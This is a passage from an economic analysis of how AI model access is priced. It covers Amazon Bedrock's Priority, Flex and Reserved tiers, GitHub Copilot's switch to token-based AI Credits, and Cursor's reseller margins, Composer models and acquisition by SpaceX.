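Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells models from many vendors, offers more options. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock service tiers* describes a Priority tier, whose requests go ahead of Standard ones, and a Flex tier, whose requests go behind them at busy times. Priority costs 75% more than Standard and Flex costs 50% less, according to the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*. In Sydney, a million output tokens from DeepSeek V3.1 cost $0.87 on Flex, $1.73 on Standard and $3.03 on Priority, so Priority costs about 3.5 times as much as Flex.

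Claude was not available in Amazon Bedrock's Priority and Flex tiers when AWS announced them in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025). Barking Iguana's *How to Match Bedrock Pricing to Workload Rhythm*, a developer's guide, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has neither tier. Its users can pay by the token, submit batches or reserve capacity.

Bedrock also counts use differently from Anthropic's own API. Barking Iguana explains that AWS deducts a request's maximum answer length from the customer's quota at the start and corrects the figure when the answer is complete. A Sonnet 4.6 request with 1,500 input tokens and a maximum answer of 8,192 takes up 9,692 tokens of quota while it runs. If the answer is 200 tokens long, the final deduction is only 2,500, because each output token counts as five. A company can therefore hit its Bedrock limit by setting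 the maximum answer length too high. For output, Anthropic's API counts only the tokens the model writes.

### When reserved capacity pays

On Bedrock's Reserved tier, customers pay a fixed monthly bill for a set number of tokens per minute, whether or not they use them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) lists terms of one or three months and a target of 99.5% availability. Traffic above the reservation goes to the Standard tier at the usual price. The service began with Sonnet 4.5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) announced its later expansion to Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

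Whether a reservation saves money depends on how much of it the customer uses:

break-even utilisation = hourly price of the reservation ÷ (tokens it allows per hour × list price per token)

Barking Iguana gives a price of $0.198 an hour for 1,000 input tokens per minute on Sonnet 4.6, on a one-month term. That reservation allows 60,000 tokens an hour, which would also cost $0.198 at the regional price of $3.30 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Output prices match in the same way, at $0.99 an hour and $16.50 per million. A one-month reservation therefore breaks even only at 100% utilisation and can never save money. A three-month term costs 10% less, so it breaks even at 90% utilisation and saves at most 10%.

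The guide uses the example of a hypothetical customer-service assistant that handles eight requests a second at peak and about two overnight. Reserving capacity for three-quarters of the peak would cost about $130,000 a month, while the same traffic would cost $76,000 on the Standard tier. The company would use only about 58% of the reserved capacity.

The extra $54,000 is effectively an insurance premium. The assistant handles about 10 million requests a month, which cost less than one cent each in tokens on average. If the reservation kept 1% of them from failing, the company would pay 54 cents per request saved. That would be reasonable when a customer is about to make a large purchase, but not when one is asking about opening hours.

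A company that cares only about saving money should reserve its overnight minimum instead. At two requests a second, that minimum is 180,000 input tokens and 24,000 output tokens a minute, which would cost about $43,400 a month on the Standard tier. If traffic never fell below that level, a three-month reservation would save about $4,300 a month, or 5% of the assistant's total bill. Small customers cannot do this, because the smallest reservation that AWS accepts, 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens a minute, costs about $21,700 a month at the one-month rate.

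### Price, queue or quota

*Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, May 2026) treats computing infrastructure as a fixed cost, so a seller of tokens needs high enough prices and well-used hardware to cover it. Electricity companies have long had the same problem, and the standard economic answer is peak-load pricing. Customers at busy times pay for the capacity, because their demand determines how much the seller needs, while customers at quiet times pay little more than the running cost.

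Suppose a vendor has enough chips to answer 100 requests an hour. At $1 per request, customers send 130 requests in a busy hour and 40 in a quiet one. If the vendor refuses the extra 30, it earns $140 over the two hours. If it raises the busy-hour price to $1.30 and demand falls to 100, it earns $170, and the customers who drop out are those who valued the answer least. With a quota, the vendor can't sort customers this way, so it may refuse an urgent request and serve a trivial one.

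A discount for waiting falls between the two. If the 30 extra requests move to the quiet hour at half price, the vendor earns $155. But customers who would have paid full price in the quiet hour may also take the discount, and each of them costs the vendor 50 cents. If more than 30 of the 40 do so, the vendor would have earned more by refusing the extra requests. Batch discounts therefore work best when they attract requests that customers would not otherwise have sent.

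Higher prices at busy times make most sense when the peak is predictable and customers can move their work. DeepSeek's night discount in 2025 showed that a model vendor can vary its prices by time of day. But a company running a help desk has to answer callers when they call, and agents' bills, already hard to predict, would be harder to predict if prices changed while the agents worked. For Anthropic, an unpopular surcharge could also drive away customers whose future spending is worth far more than the extra revenue from the surcharge.

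Queues suit work that loses little value overnight, so batch processing is the easiest use of them to justify. Quotas are the best tool against sudden surges because the vendor can apply them within seconds and stop one customer's runaway program from crowding out everyone else, but they are a poor way to handle a shortage that recurs every weekday. Anthropic's published limits don't vary by time of day, so they do nothing to move work into quiet hours. A night discount for ordinary requests, or higher limits at night, would help move jobs that need an answer in seconds but can start at any time.

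### Shortages and workarounds

The clearest evidence of shortages comes from Anthropic, which blamed strained capacity for the weekly subscription limits it introduced in 2025. On a help page, Anthropic tells users who see a message about "unexpected capacity constraints" that the service is working normally under high demand, and that the problem usually passes as demand shifts during the day. This daily cycle suggests a shortage of chips at peak times more than the effect of a few heavy users.

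API limits have since risen. In late 2025, the lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute on Sonnet 4.5. The Start tier now allows 2 million input tokens (67 times as many) and 400,000 output tokens (50 times as many) a minute on Sonnet 5.5. New chips probably explain part of the rise. Better software and greater trust in new customers may also have contributed.

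Shortages also differ between clouds. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Google "the ultimate supply-constrained business" and expected it to add much less capacity for selling Claude than Amazon would. A company whose requests fail on one cloud may therefore find capacity for the same model on another. Bedrock can also send requests to any of its regions with capacity, and according to Barking Iguana, Sonnet 4.6 customers in most regions have to use this routing.

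Some businesses reserve capacity for peaks they can predict. *Balance cost, performance & reliability for AI at enterprise scale* (Dean, Desai and Mehta, 2025) describes how Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, uses Bedrock's Reserved tier for its seasonal traffic. Because terms can be as short as one month, such a company can avoid paying for idle capacity during the rest of the year.

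Some companies can change when and how they send requests. For a weekly report that staff need on Sunday afternoon, Barking Iguana recommends submitting a batch on Saturday evening, which would cut the cost in its example from $7,392 to $3,696 a month. A company can also run its own queue that sends urgent requests before routine ones, and retry refused requests only after the wait the vendor specifies. Anthropic lets administrators set lower limits for individual projects, so an experiment cannot use up the allowance of a product that customers depend on.

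Switching to a second vendor during a shortage is harder for agents than for chat. The second vendor has not cached the agents' histories, so it has to process each one in full as fresh input. If the 1,500 agents in the earlier example all switched at once, they would send about 89 million tokens, which would take about nine minutes to read in at a limit of 10 million input tokens a minute. If the second vendor also applied ramp limits like Anthropic's, an idle account would start with a much lower allowance. A company that wants a dependable fallback therefore has to send it some work every day, even when its main vendor has room.

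## GitHub Copilot: from a price per seat to a price per token

Many companies buy access to Claude and GPT models through another company's product instead of an API. One such product is Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects. GitHub first charged for Copilot by the seat, then by the request, and has charged by the token since June 2026.

### From seats to premium requests

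Copilot began by suggesting the next lines of code as a developer typed. Individuals paid $10 a month, and Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot Enterprise is Now Available* gives a launch price of $39 per user for the version aimed at large organisations. A flat price suited this product because suggestions are short and a person can only type so fast. GitHub still doesn't meter suggestions, presumably because they cost little to serve.

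The flat price stopped working when GitHub added chat, agents and a choice of models, because two developers with the same seat could now cost GitHub vastly different amounts. GitHub responded by giving each plan a monthly number of "premium requests" for advanced tasks and selling more to customers who ran out, as Licensing School's *GitHub Copilot moves to usage-based billing* describes. A prompt to an expensive model used up several premium requests. According to *Supreme Model Picker*, a personal page about Copilot's pricing, a prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 counted as 7.5 requests at an introductory rate.

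Premium requests reflected which model a customer chose, but not how long it worked. GitHub counted the user's prompt and ignored the tool calls an agent then made. *Supreme Model Picker* estimates that token use differs nearly a thousandfold between the lightest and heaviest kinds of Copilot work.

Suppose a premium request cost four cents, so that a prompt to Opus 4.7 cost 30 cents. A customer would have paid that price whether the prompt was a short question that used a cent's worth of tokens or started an agent session that used $10 worth. Customers could save money by packing as much work as possible into each prompt, which made the average prompt more expensive to serve.

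GitHub could raise a model's multiplier, but that also raised the price of short questions. *Supreme Model Picker* notes a jump in the multiplier from 1.25 to 7.5 with no difference in the list price per token, and attributes it partly to how much reasoning the model wrote. A sixfold increase might cover the average session, but it would still undercharge for the longest ones and drive light users towards other models.

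### Why GitHub changed the unit again

On 27 April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace premium requests with AI Credits on 1 June. Its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, wrote that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. He added that GitHub had absorbed much of the rising cost of serving the models and could not keep doing so. Seat prices had not changed since January, but devtake's *GitHub Copilot kills premium requests on June 1* (2026) repeats a report by the technology writer Ed Zitron that the weekly cost of running Copilot had nearly doubled over the same period.

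GitHub also seems to have been short of computing capacity. A week before the announcement, it tightened the individual plans and stopped letting companies buy Copilot Business online, describing both steps as reliability and performance measures. Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, connects the pricing change to service disruptions earlier in the year, which officials blamed partly on high-volume users and growing demand. A vendor that only loses money on heavy users can limit those users, so turning away new customers of every kind makes more sense if the service is struggling to handle existing ones.

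Individuals on annual plans kept premium requests until their plans expired, but GitHub raised their multipliers on 1 June, so the same number of requests covered less work.

### What a seat includes

GitHub kept the seat prices for Business and Enterprise and included credits worth the same amount.

| | Business | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price per user | $19 | $39 |
| Credits included per user | 1,900 | 3,900 |
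| Value at $0.01 per credit | $19 | $39 |
| Promotional allowance for existing customers, June to August 2026 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

GitHub prices input, cached and output tokens at each model's published API rates and converts the total to credits. Code completions and "next edit" suggestions remain free on paid plans. Automatic code review uses both credits and minutes on GitHub Actions, a separate service that runs automated jobs.

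A company's credits go into one shared pool. If nine people on a ten-seat Business plan use 500 credits each and the tenth uses 10,000, the total is 14,500 of the pool's 19,000 credits, and the company pays nothing extra. If each person had a separate allowance of 1,900 credits, the tenth would exceed it by 8,100 and the company would owe another $81, even though the other nine people would leave most of their credits unused.

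Unused credits do not carry over, and the pool resets at midnight UTC on the first of each month, according to the Indiana Office of Technology, which manages Copilot for the state's agencies. A company that uses less than its pool in July and exceeds it in August therefore pays for extra credits in August, even though it had paid for credits it didn't use in July.

Once the pool is empty, further credits cost one cent each if the company allows paid usage. If it does not, GitHub blocks every feature that needs credits. Under premium requests, people who ran out could continue with a cheaper model, but GitHub ended that option in June. Licensing School's *GitHub Pre-Purchase Plans* describes two ways to prepay, one for extra Copilot credits and one that also covers licences and other GitHub services.

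### Ten sessions for $19

An agent session might run on a model that costs $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

| Tokens | Number | Cost | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $0.40 | 40 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | $0.80 | 80 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.60 | 60 |
| Total | 2,130,000 | $1.80 | 180 |

The 1,900 credits in a Business seat cover ten such sessions, and an Enterprise seat covers 21. A developer who runs one session every working day would use up a Business seat's credits about halfway through the month.

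The result depends heavily on the price of cached text, which makes up 94% of the tokens in this example. Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5 match the example's, except that Anthropic charges half as much to reread cached text and adds a charge for storing it. At those prices, the session would cost $1.50 if the agent stored all its new input, and a Business seat would cover twelve such sessions. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists similar storage charges for newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol.

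Choosing a smaller model saves much more. In the Indiana price list, GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens, $0.025 per million cached input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, so a session with the same number of tokens would use 13.5 credits. If the weaker model could do the work, a Business seat would cover 140 sessions.

### A minimum bill instead of a fixed fee

Economists call a fixed fee plus a price per unit a two-part tariff. Anthropic's Enterprise plan is a simple case, with a seat fee of $20 and API rates from the first token. Copilot Business looks similar, but its seat fee also buys credits. If a company has N seats and uses Q credits in a month, and Q is more than its pool, then:

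monthly bill = $19 × N + $0.01 × (Q − 1,900 × N)

Each $19 seat includes credits worth exactly $19. A company with N seats that uses Q credits therefore pays $19 × N if it stays within its pool of included credits, and $0.01 × Q if it goes over.

A company with 100 Copilot seats pays $1,900 for any usage up to 190,000 credits. If it uses 500,000 credits, it pays $5,000, the same as the tokens would cost at API rates with no seat fee. It would pay $7,000 for the same metered use on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Copilot's seat fee is therefore a minimum bill, and only companies that leave credits unused pay more than API rates for what they use, though the fee also covers unlimited code completions.

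Pricing theory helps explain why a vendor would combine a fixed fee with a charge for usage. If all customers were alike, the vendor would do best to charge for each session at cost and make its profit from the fee. Customers would then run exactly the sessions that were worth more to them than they cost to serve. When customers differ widely, a fee low enough for light users collects little from heavy ones, so the vendor earns more by lowering the fee and charging more than cost for each session.

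Suppose a vendor has ten customers, and each session costs it 40 cents. Nine are light users. Each would run ten sessions a month if sessions were free, and one fewer for every 20 cents added to the price per session. At any price, the tenth customer runs ten times as many sessions as a light user. The vendor wants to keep all ten, so it sets the highest fee that a light user would accept.

| | Monthly fee | Price per session | Sessions | Vendor's profit |
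|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $10.00 | $0.00 | 190 | $24 |
| Fee, with sessions at cost | $6.40 | $0.40 | 152 | $64 |
| Fee, with sessions above cost | $2.50 | $1.00 | 95 | $82 |

The flat fee earns the least because customers run many sessions that are worth less to them than the 40 cents each one costs to serve. Charging more than cost raises profit, mostly from the heavy user, but it also discourages some sessions worth running.

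In *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin studied a more complex form of this problem, in which a single seller offers several versions of a language model to users with different tasks. The seller can earn the most with a menu of two-part tariffs that puts higher markups on more intensive users.

GitHub's individual plans do nearly the opposite. ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* (2026), a record of GitHub's plans page on 26 August, shows $15 of credits on the $10 Pro plan, $70 on the $39 Pro+ plan and $200 on the $100 Max plan. Each dollar of the subscription therefore buys $1.50 of credits on Pro, rising to $2 on Max. Competition could explain the difference, since GitHub is not the only seller. SemiAnalysis found in June that Claude's individual plans allowed usage worth 20 to 40 times their price, which gives heavy users a strong reason to leave Copilot.

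Companies on Copilot Business or Enterprise get no such bonus. They get one dollar of credits for each dollar they pay, even though a token costs the same to serve to a company as to a hobbyist. GitHub may expect companies to be less likely than individuals to switch providers, as Anthropic seems to expect of customers with more than 150 users.

API list prices are also well above the cost of serving a model, but GitHub doesn't necessarily keep the difference. It has to pay for the models it resells, so its margin depends on its terms with the model makers and on how many credits customers leave unused.

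### Budgets and blocked users

Metered pricing leads people to use less only if they see the price and pay it. By default, developers at a company don't see or pay it, because their employer pays. Until July 2026, many could not see how many credits they had used. According to GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026), the usage page had shown only a percentage of a personal budget, and many users had no such budget.

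Employers therefore need budgets. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* explains that each request has to pass up to three checks:

1. GitHub checks the user's personal budget, if there is one, and blocks the request if the user has reached it.
2. GitHub takes the credits from the shared pool if any remain.
3. If the pool is empty, GitHub charges for extra credits and checks the budget of the user's department, organisation or whole company.

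Personal budgets cover both pooled and extra credits, and always stop the user at the limit. The wider budgets cover only extra credits, and charges continue past the limit unless an administrator turns on the setting "Stop usage when budget limit is reached".

GitHub gives the example of a company with 400 Business seats and a $5,000 budget for extra credits. Its seats cost $7,600 and its maximum bill is $12,600. If the company also gave every user a personal budget of $40 and everybody spent it all, they would use 1.6 million credits, 840,000 more than the pool holds, at an extra cost of $8,400. With the stop setting on, GitHub would block people after $5,000 of extra use, although many would still have money in their personal budgets. With the setting off, the bill would reach $16,000.

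A blocked user has to wait until the next month begins or an administrator raises the budget. Code completions still work in the meantime.

When users share a pool of credits, one person can use them all. The University of Minnesota's *What's New on the UMN Enterprise* (2026) reports that after reviewing June's use, administrators limited each user to 40,000 credits a month ($400) to control "runaway spend". That is enough for 222 of the sessions in the earlier example. It also equals the credits that 21 Business seats now contribute, so the cap is meant for extreme cases and should not affect most staff. Users can request more.

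Indiana limits Copilot use by agency instead of by individual. No agency can draw more from the state's pool than its own seats contribute, so an agency with many developers can't use up the credits of one with few. The limit also gives up some of the benefit of pooling, because one agency's spare credits can't cover another's busy month. Employers can also restrict who gets Copilot, as AT&T has done.

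GitHub's *Managing AI credits* recommends that companies review usage weekly during the move to the new billing, give guidance on which models suit which tasks, and eventually charge departments for what they use. This takes staff time that a flat price per seat did not require.

### Objections, reopened sign-ups and bills

Developers objected to the change as soon as GitHub announced it. Enterprise DNA's *GitHub Copilot Ends Flat Pricing June 1* (2026) reports more than 400 comments and nearly 900 downvotes on the announcement thread. Devtake lists issues including expiring credits, the loss of the cheaper fallback model and the higher multipliers on annual plans. Individuals also complained that only businesses would get promotional credits. GitHub partly addressed that complaint by raising Pro subscribers' monthly credits from the $10 it originally promised to $15 by August.

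Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst Foley quotes, warned that credits depend on things customers find hard to predict and govern, such as the number of tokens processed. Bai and colleagues found that agent costs were erratic, which supports his warning.

GitHub continued to restrict new customers after metering began. On 1 September, three months after the switch, it began to reopen Business and Enterprise sign-ups for customers who pay by credit card or PayPal. It is less clear whether GitHub has lifted the pause on individual plans. ChangeRadar still showed the pause in late August, but SAMexpert's *GitHub Copilot licensing guide* reports that GitHub had lifted it.

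Flat pricing alone does not explain why GitHub kept business sign-ups closed after 1 June. The conditions for reopening suggest that it was also worried about customers who would not pay. GitHub (2026) announced stricter vetting of accounts and began to require payment for each seat before the user gets access. When it launched credits, GitHub (2026) had already said that it might limit how many extra credits individuals could buy, based on their usage patterns, billing history and account verification. When customers pay afterwards, someone with a fraudulent account can run up a large bill for tokens and leave it unpaid. A chip shortage could also have contributed to the delay.

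GitHub's incentives also changed with the billing unit. When it charged by the request, it saved money if each request used fewer tokens, but now it earns revenue on every token beyond the pool. On 28 September, GitHub changed the default effort for code reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced", except where administrators had explicitly chosen Lite. Many administrators probably never open the setting, so the default should matter, as it does for the casual users in Gundogan and colleagues' model. Balanced reviews may well be better, but companies that left the setting alone are likely to have used more credits.

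By default, each of those reviews counts against the quota of the member it is associated with. In October, GitHub introduced an option to charge reviews to the organisation instead, so that they no longer use up a developer's own credits (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

There is little public evidence of how bills changed. Minnesota's notice shows that at least one large customer found heavy use in the first month and restricted it, but it does not give the university's spending or show whether total use fell. The end of the promotional credits must have raised some bills. A company with 100 Business seats that used 300,000 credits a month would have paid $1,900 in August and $3,000 in September, 58% more for the same use. If it had used fewer than 190,000 credits a month, it would have paid $1,900 in both months.

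*GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents now start 40% of pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub. In late October, GitHub introduced Copilot Fusion, which divides a task among several models to reduce cost. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which Fusion's most powerful setting cost $5.59 per task. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 cost $11.42 per task and scored two points higher.

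If Copilot customers pay the cost measured in the test, a Business seat's monthly credits cover three of these tasks. Fusion also reduces what GitHub can charge for each task, but a customer who switched to Claude Code would pay GitHub nothing for the task.

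## Cursor: a company that resells other companies' models

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents. Anysphere, the startup that created it, bought most of its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other vendors, and paid what they charged per token. GitHub also resells models, but it is owned by Microsoft, while Cursor had no wealthy owner until SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Cursor's main suppliers were also selling their own coding agents to the same developers.

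### From 500 requests to $20 of tokens

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that each request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. Extra requests cost a fixed four cents each, according to Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*, so 500 of them cost $20, the same as the plan.

On 16 June, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with at least $20 of model use at API prices. According to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, the company also removed the limits on tool calls and gave subscribers unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.

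Cursor estimated that the new plan's $20 covered about 225 typical requests to Sonnet 4, compared with 250 under the old plan. But the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. A developer whose Sonnet requests averaged 89 cents could now make only 22 a month before paying extra. Under the old plan, 250 such requests would have cost Cursor more than $220 at API prices. The old plan also let people continue in a slow queue after their 500 requests ran out.

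Many subscribers thought "unlimited" covered every model. One wrote on Cursor's forum that they had never come near the old limit, but had carelessly sent large amounts of context under the new plan because they believed it was unlimited. In July, Cursor (2025) apologised for communicating the change badly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. It let existing customers keep request-based pricing for the time being.

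Cursor also promised to sell further use of outside models "at cost". If Cursor paid list price for those models, a subscriber who used the full $20 allowance left it no money for its own staff and servers. It could make money from unused allowances, from any supplier discounts, and by choosing cheap models in Auto. Another forum user asked what Cursor offered beyond the tokens they could buy directly from the model vendors.

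### The same subscriber at two companies

A developer who pays Cursor $20 a month might use tokens worth $60 at list price. If Cursor pays list price and doesn't charge for the extra use, it loses $40. If serving costs Anthropic 25% of list price, it can serve the same developer on its own $20 plan for $15 and keep $5.

| Monthly use at list price | Cursor keeps | Anthropic keeps on its own plan | Anthropic keeps when selling to Cursor |
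|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $17.50 | $7.50 |
| $20 | $0 | $15 | $15 |
| $60 | −$40 | $5 | $45 |
| $80 | −$60 | $0 | $60 |
| $400 | −$380 | −$80 | $300 |

Anthropic can therefore allow four times as much use as Cursor before it loses money. Cursor would need a 75% discount from list price to match that. Cursor can avoid a loss by charging for use beyond $20, but then the developer pays an extra $60 for tokens that Anthropic includes in a $20 plan.

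The Decoder, citing Forbes, reports that Cursor's internal analysis estimated in 2025 that a subscriber to its rival Anthropic's $200 plan could use up to $2,000 worth of tokens. Another person who had seen such analyses later put the maximum at $5,000. Both figures are probably based on API token prices, like the $8,000 that SemiAnalysis measured in June 2026.

The last column of the table makes it doubtful that Anthropic set out to ruin Cursor, because Anthropic earns far more from a heavy user who stays with Cursor than from one who moves to Claude Code. But light users are worth more to Anthropic on its own plan, and Cursor can move its customers to another vendor's model by changing a default. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want its own subscribers, even if it loses money on some of them.

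*Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, August 2025) reported that Cursor's overall gross margin was negative. The largest losses came from a subset of individual subscribers, while enterprise contracts, which charged for both seats and usage, had far better margins. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the gross margin was −23%, according to The Information, so Cursor spent $1.23 on direct costs for each dollar of revenue. Based on Sacra's estimate of $1.2 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, the gross loss for the quarter was about $70 million.

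Cursor's true serving costs may have been even higher. The Information discusses Cursor as an example of how startups can improve their gross margins by booking part of their serving costs as marketing.

Cursor had begun metering seven months earlier, but it let existing customers keep their old plans at first and seems to have let some subscribers go well past their allowance without paying extra. Soon after the change, one subscriber reported an in-app message that the $20 plan had saved them $200 in model use that month.

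### Two margins on one task

When a supplier and a reseller each add a margin, the customer can pay more than a single company would charge, while the two companies earn less in total. Economists call this double marginalisation.

Suppose a coding task costs $2 to serve, and at a price of p dollars customers buy 100 − 10p tasks a month. A company that owns both the model and the editor earns:

profit = (p − 2) × (100 − 10p)

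Its profit is highest at a price of $6. If the model's owner instead charges a separate editor company w dollars per task, the editor's best price is (10 + w) ÷ 2, and customers buy 50 − 5w tasks. The model's owner earns (w − 2) × (50 − 5w), which is highest when w is also $6. The editor adds its own margin and charges customers $8.

| | Wholesale price | Customer's price | Tasks | Model owner's profit | Editor's profit | Total profit |
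|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | none | $6 | 40 | $160 in all | | $160 |
| Separate companies | $6 | $8 | 20 | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Owner sells to many competing editors | $6 | $6 | 40 | $160 | $0 | $160 |

In 2025, Cursor was closest to the bottom row. Developers could easily switch to Claude Code or Copilot, so Cursor had little room to add a margin, and the profit went to its suppliers. Its suppliers' flat-price plans then pushed Cursor's margin below zero, and investors covered the losses. A business is more likely to pay two full margins when it buys specialised software with no close substitute, such as a tool for one branch of medicine.

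Two companies can avoid the problem without merging. The supplier can sell tokens at close to the cost of serving them and take its profit as a fixed fee, so its margin no longer adds to the reseller's cost for each task. The reseller can also find a cheaper supplier or make its own model.

### Cheaper routing and the Composer models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Dotan called it a potential life raft for Cursor because it gave the company an alternative to Anthropic. Competition between suppliers lowers a reseller's costs only if the reseller can move work between them, and Auto lets Cursor do that without asking the customer.

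Cursor also trained its own coding models, called Composer. Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, cost seven times as much per token as Composer 2, released in March.

The table lists prices and CursorBench scores. The prices come from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). CursorBench is a set of tasks that Cursor drew from its own engineers' work.

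| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | CursorBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $17.50 | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $2.50 | 61.3 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $7.50 | Same model, served faster |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 58.2 |

Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, slightly below Opus 4.6 at 75.8 and GPT-5.4 at 76.8. In March 2026, Cursor could offer a model close to the best at a tenth of Opus's price, though newer models have since overtaken all three.

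The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor built its model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, partly because Kimi runs efficiently. Kimi has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor trained it further on code, then on realistic programming tasks with rewards for good results. This raised its CursorBench score from 36.0 to 61.3. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

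The training also discouraged waste. Cursor subtracted a penalty from the model's reward according to its effort, x, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort carry a penalty of 2 points, but three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The model therefore learns to finish easy jobs quickly while still working at length on hard ones. When customers pay a flat subscription, Cursor keeps the money this saves.

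The technical report compares Composer's cost with the API prices of rival models. This is the right comparison for Cursor, since it has to pay Anthropic's price to use Opus. It does not show that Composer is cheaper to run than Opus, because Opus's price includes Anthropic's margin.

If the $60 developer's tokens all came from Opus 4.6, the same number from Composer 2 would cost $6 at its list price. If that price covers Cursor's costs, Cursor breaks even on the $20 subscription once Composer handles 74% of the work. With Composer 2 Fast, which Cursor made the default, the share is 95% if the higher price reflects a higher cost. On individual plans, Cursor gave Composer an allowance separate from the one for outside models, which encourages subscribers to use it.

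Sacra estimates that Cursor was making a slight gross profit by April 2026, and credits Composer and cheaper routing. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the mix of customers probably helped too. Large companies accounted for about 60% of revenue by then, and The Decoder reports that business plans were profitable while consumer plans still lost money.

### SpaceX buys Cursor and OpenAI withdraws

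Composer reduced Cursor's dependence on its rivals but did not end it. The Decoder suggests that growing competition from OpenAI and Anthropic made Cursor more willing to sell itself to a company with plenty of money and chips. SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, completed the purchase on 14 August 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue by the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

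Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and it immediately withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor.

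IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the decision as a competitive move that strengthens Codex. According to the jobs site Simplify's summary of a Wired report, Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion in annualised revenue from it. OpenAI would need to win many of Cursor's users for Codex to make up for losing that revenue, so its stated concern about SpaceX may well have mattered in the decision.

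OpenAI later extended access past the November date without announcing a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November, and it still offers models from Anthropic and Google. SpaceX now owns both an editor and a model, so it can sell Grok through the editor with a single margin, but it still pays its rivals' margins on their models. Composer 2.5 is still built on Kimi K2.5, though Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division.

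A company that builds on somebody else's model runs the same risk on a smaller scale. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to switch, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Such a company therefore has to negotiate its own notice period, and should check what happens to its model access if it is sold.

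### What a cloud company earns on the same tokens

Cloud companies also sell other firms' models, but usually on much better terms than Cursor had. Suppose a customer buys tokens with a list price of $100 that cost $25 to serve.

| Seller | Pays the model's owner | Pays to serve | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller that buys at list price | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud company on a 20% commission | $80 | $0 | $20 |
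| Microsoft selling OpenAI's models, old terms | $20 | $25 | $55 |
| Microsoft selling OpenAI's models, new terms | $0 | $25 | $75 |
| Model's owner selling directly | $0 | $25 | $75 |

The commission is the same illustrative rate used earlier for the cloud companies that sell Claude. There, the model's owner pays for serving, often by renting chips from the same cloud company, which profits from the chips as well as the commission.

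Microsoft's position is unusual because it runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud. The Information reported in spring 2026 that Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling those models. In exchange, Microsoft lost the exclusive right to sell them, so OpenAI can now sell through other clouds. The $75 in the table makes Microsoft look as well placed as a model's owner, but it excludes Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, just as the owner's $75 excludes the cost of training.

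A commission also avoids most of the harm from double marginalisation if the model's owner sets the customer's price. In the earlier example, an owner who keeps 80% of each sale would earn the most by charging $6.25, compared with $6 for a single company and $8 when a separate reseller adds its own margin. Total profit would be $159, compared with $160 for a single company. Buying a model through a cloud company therefore need not cost much more than buying it directly.

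### Seats, credits and completed tasks

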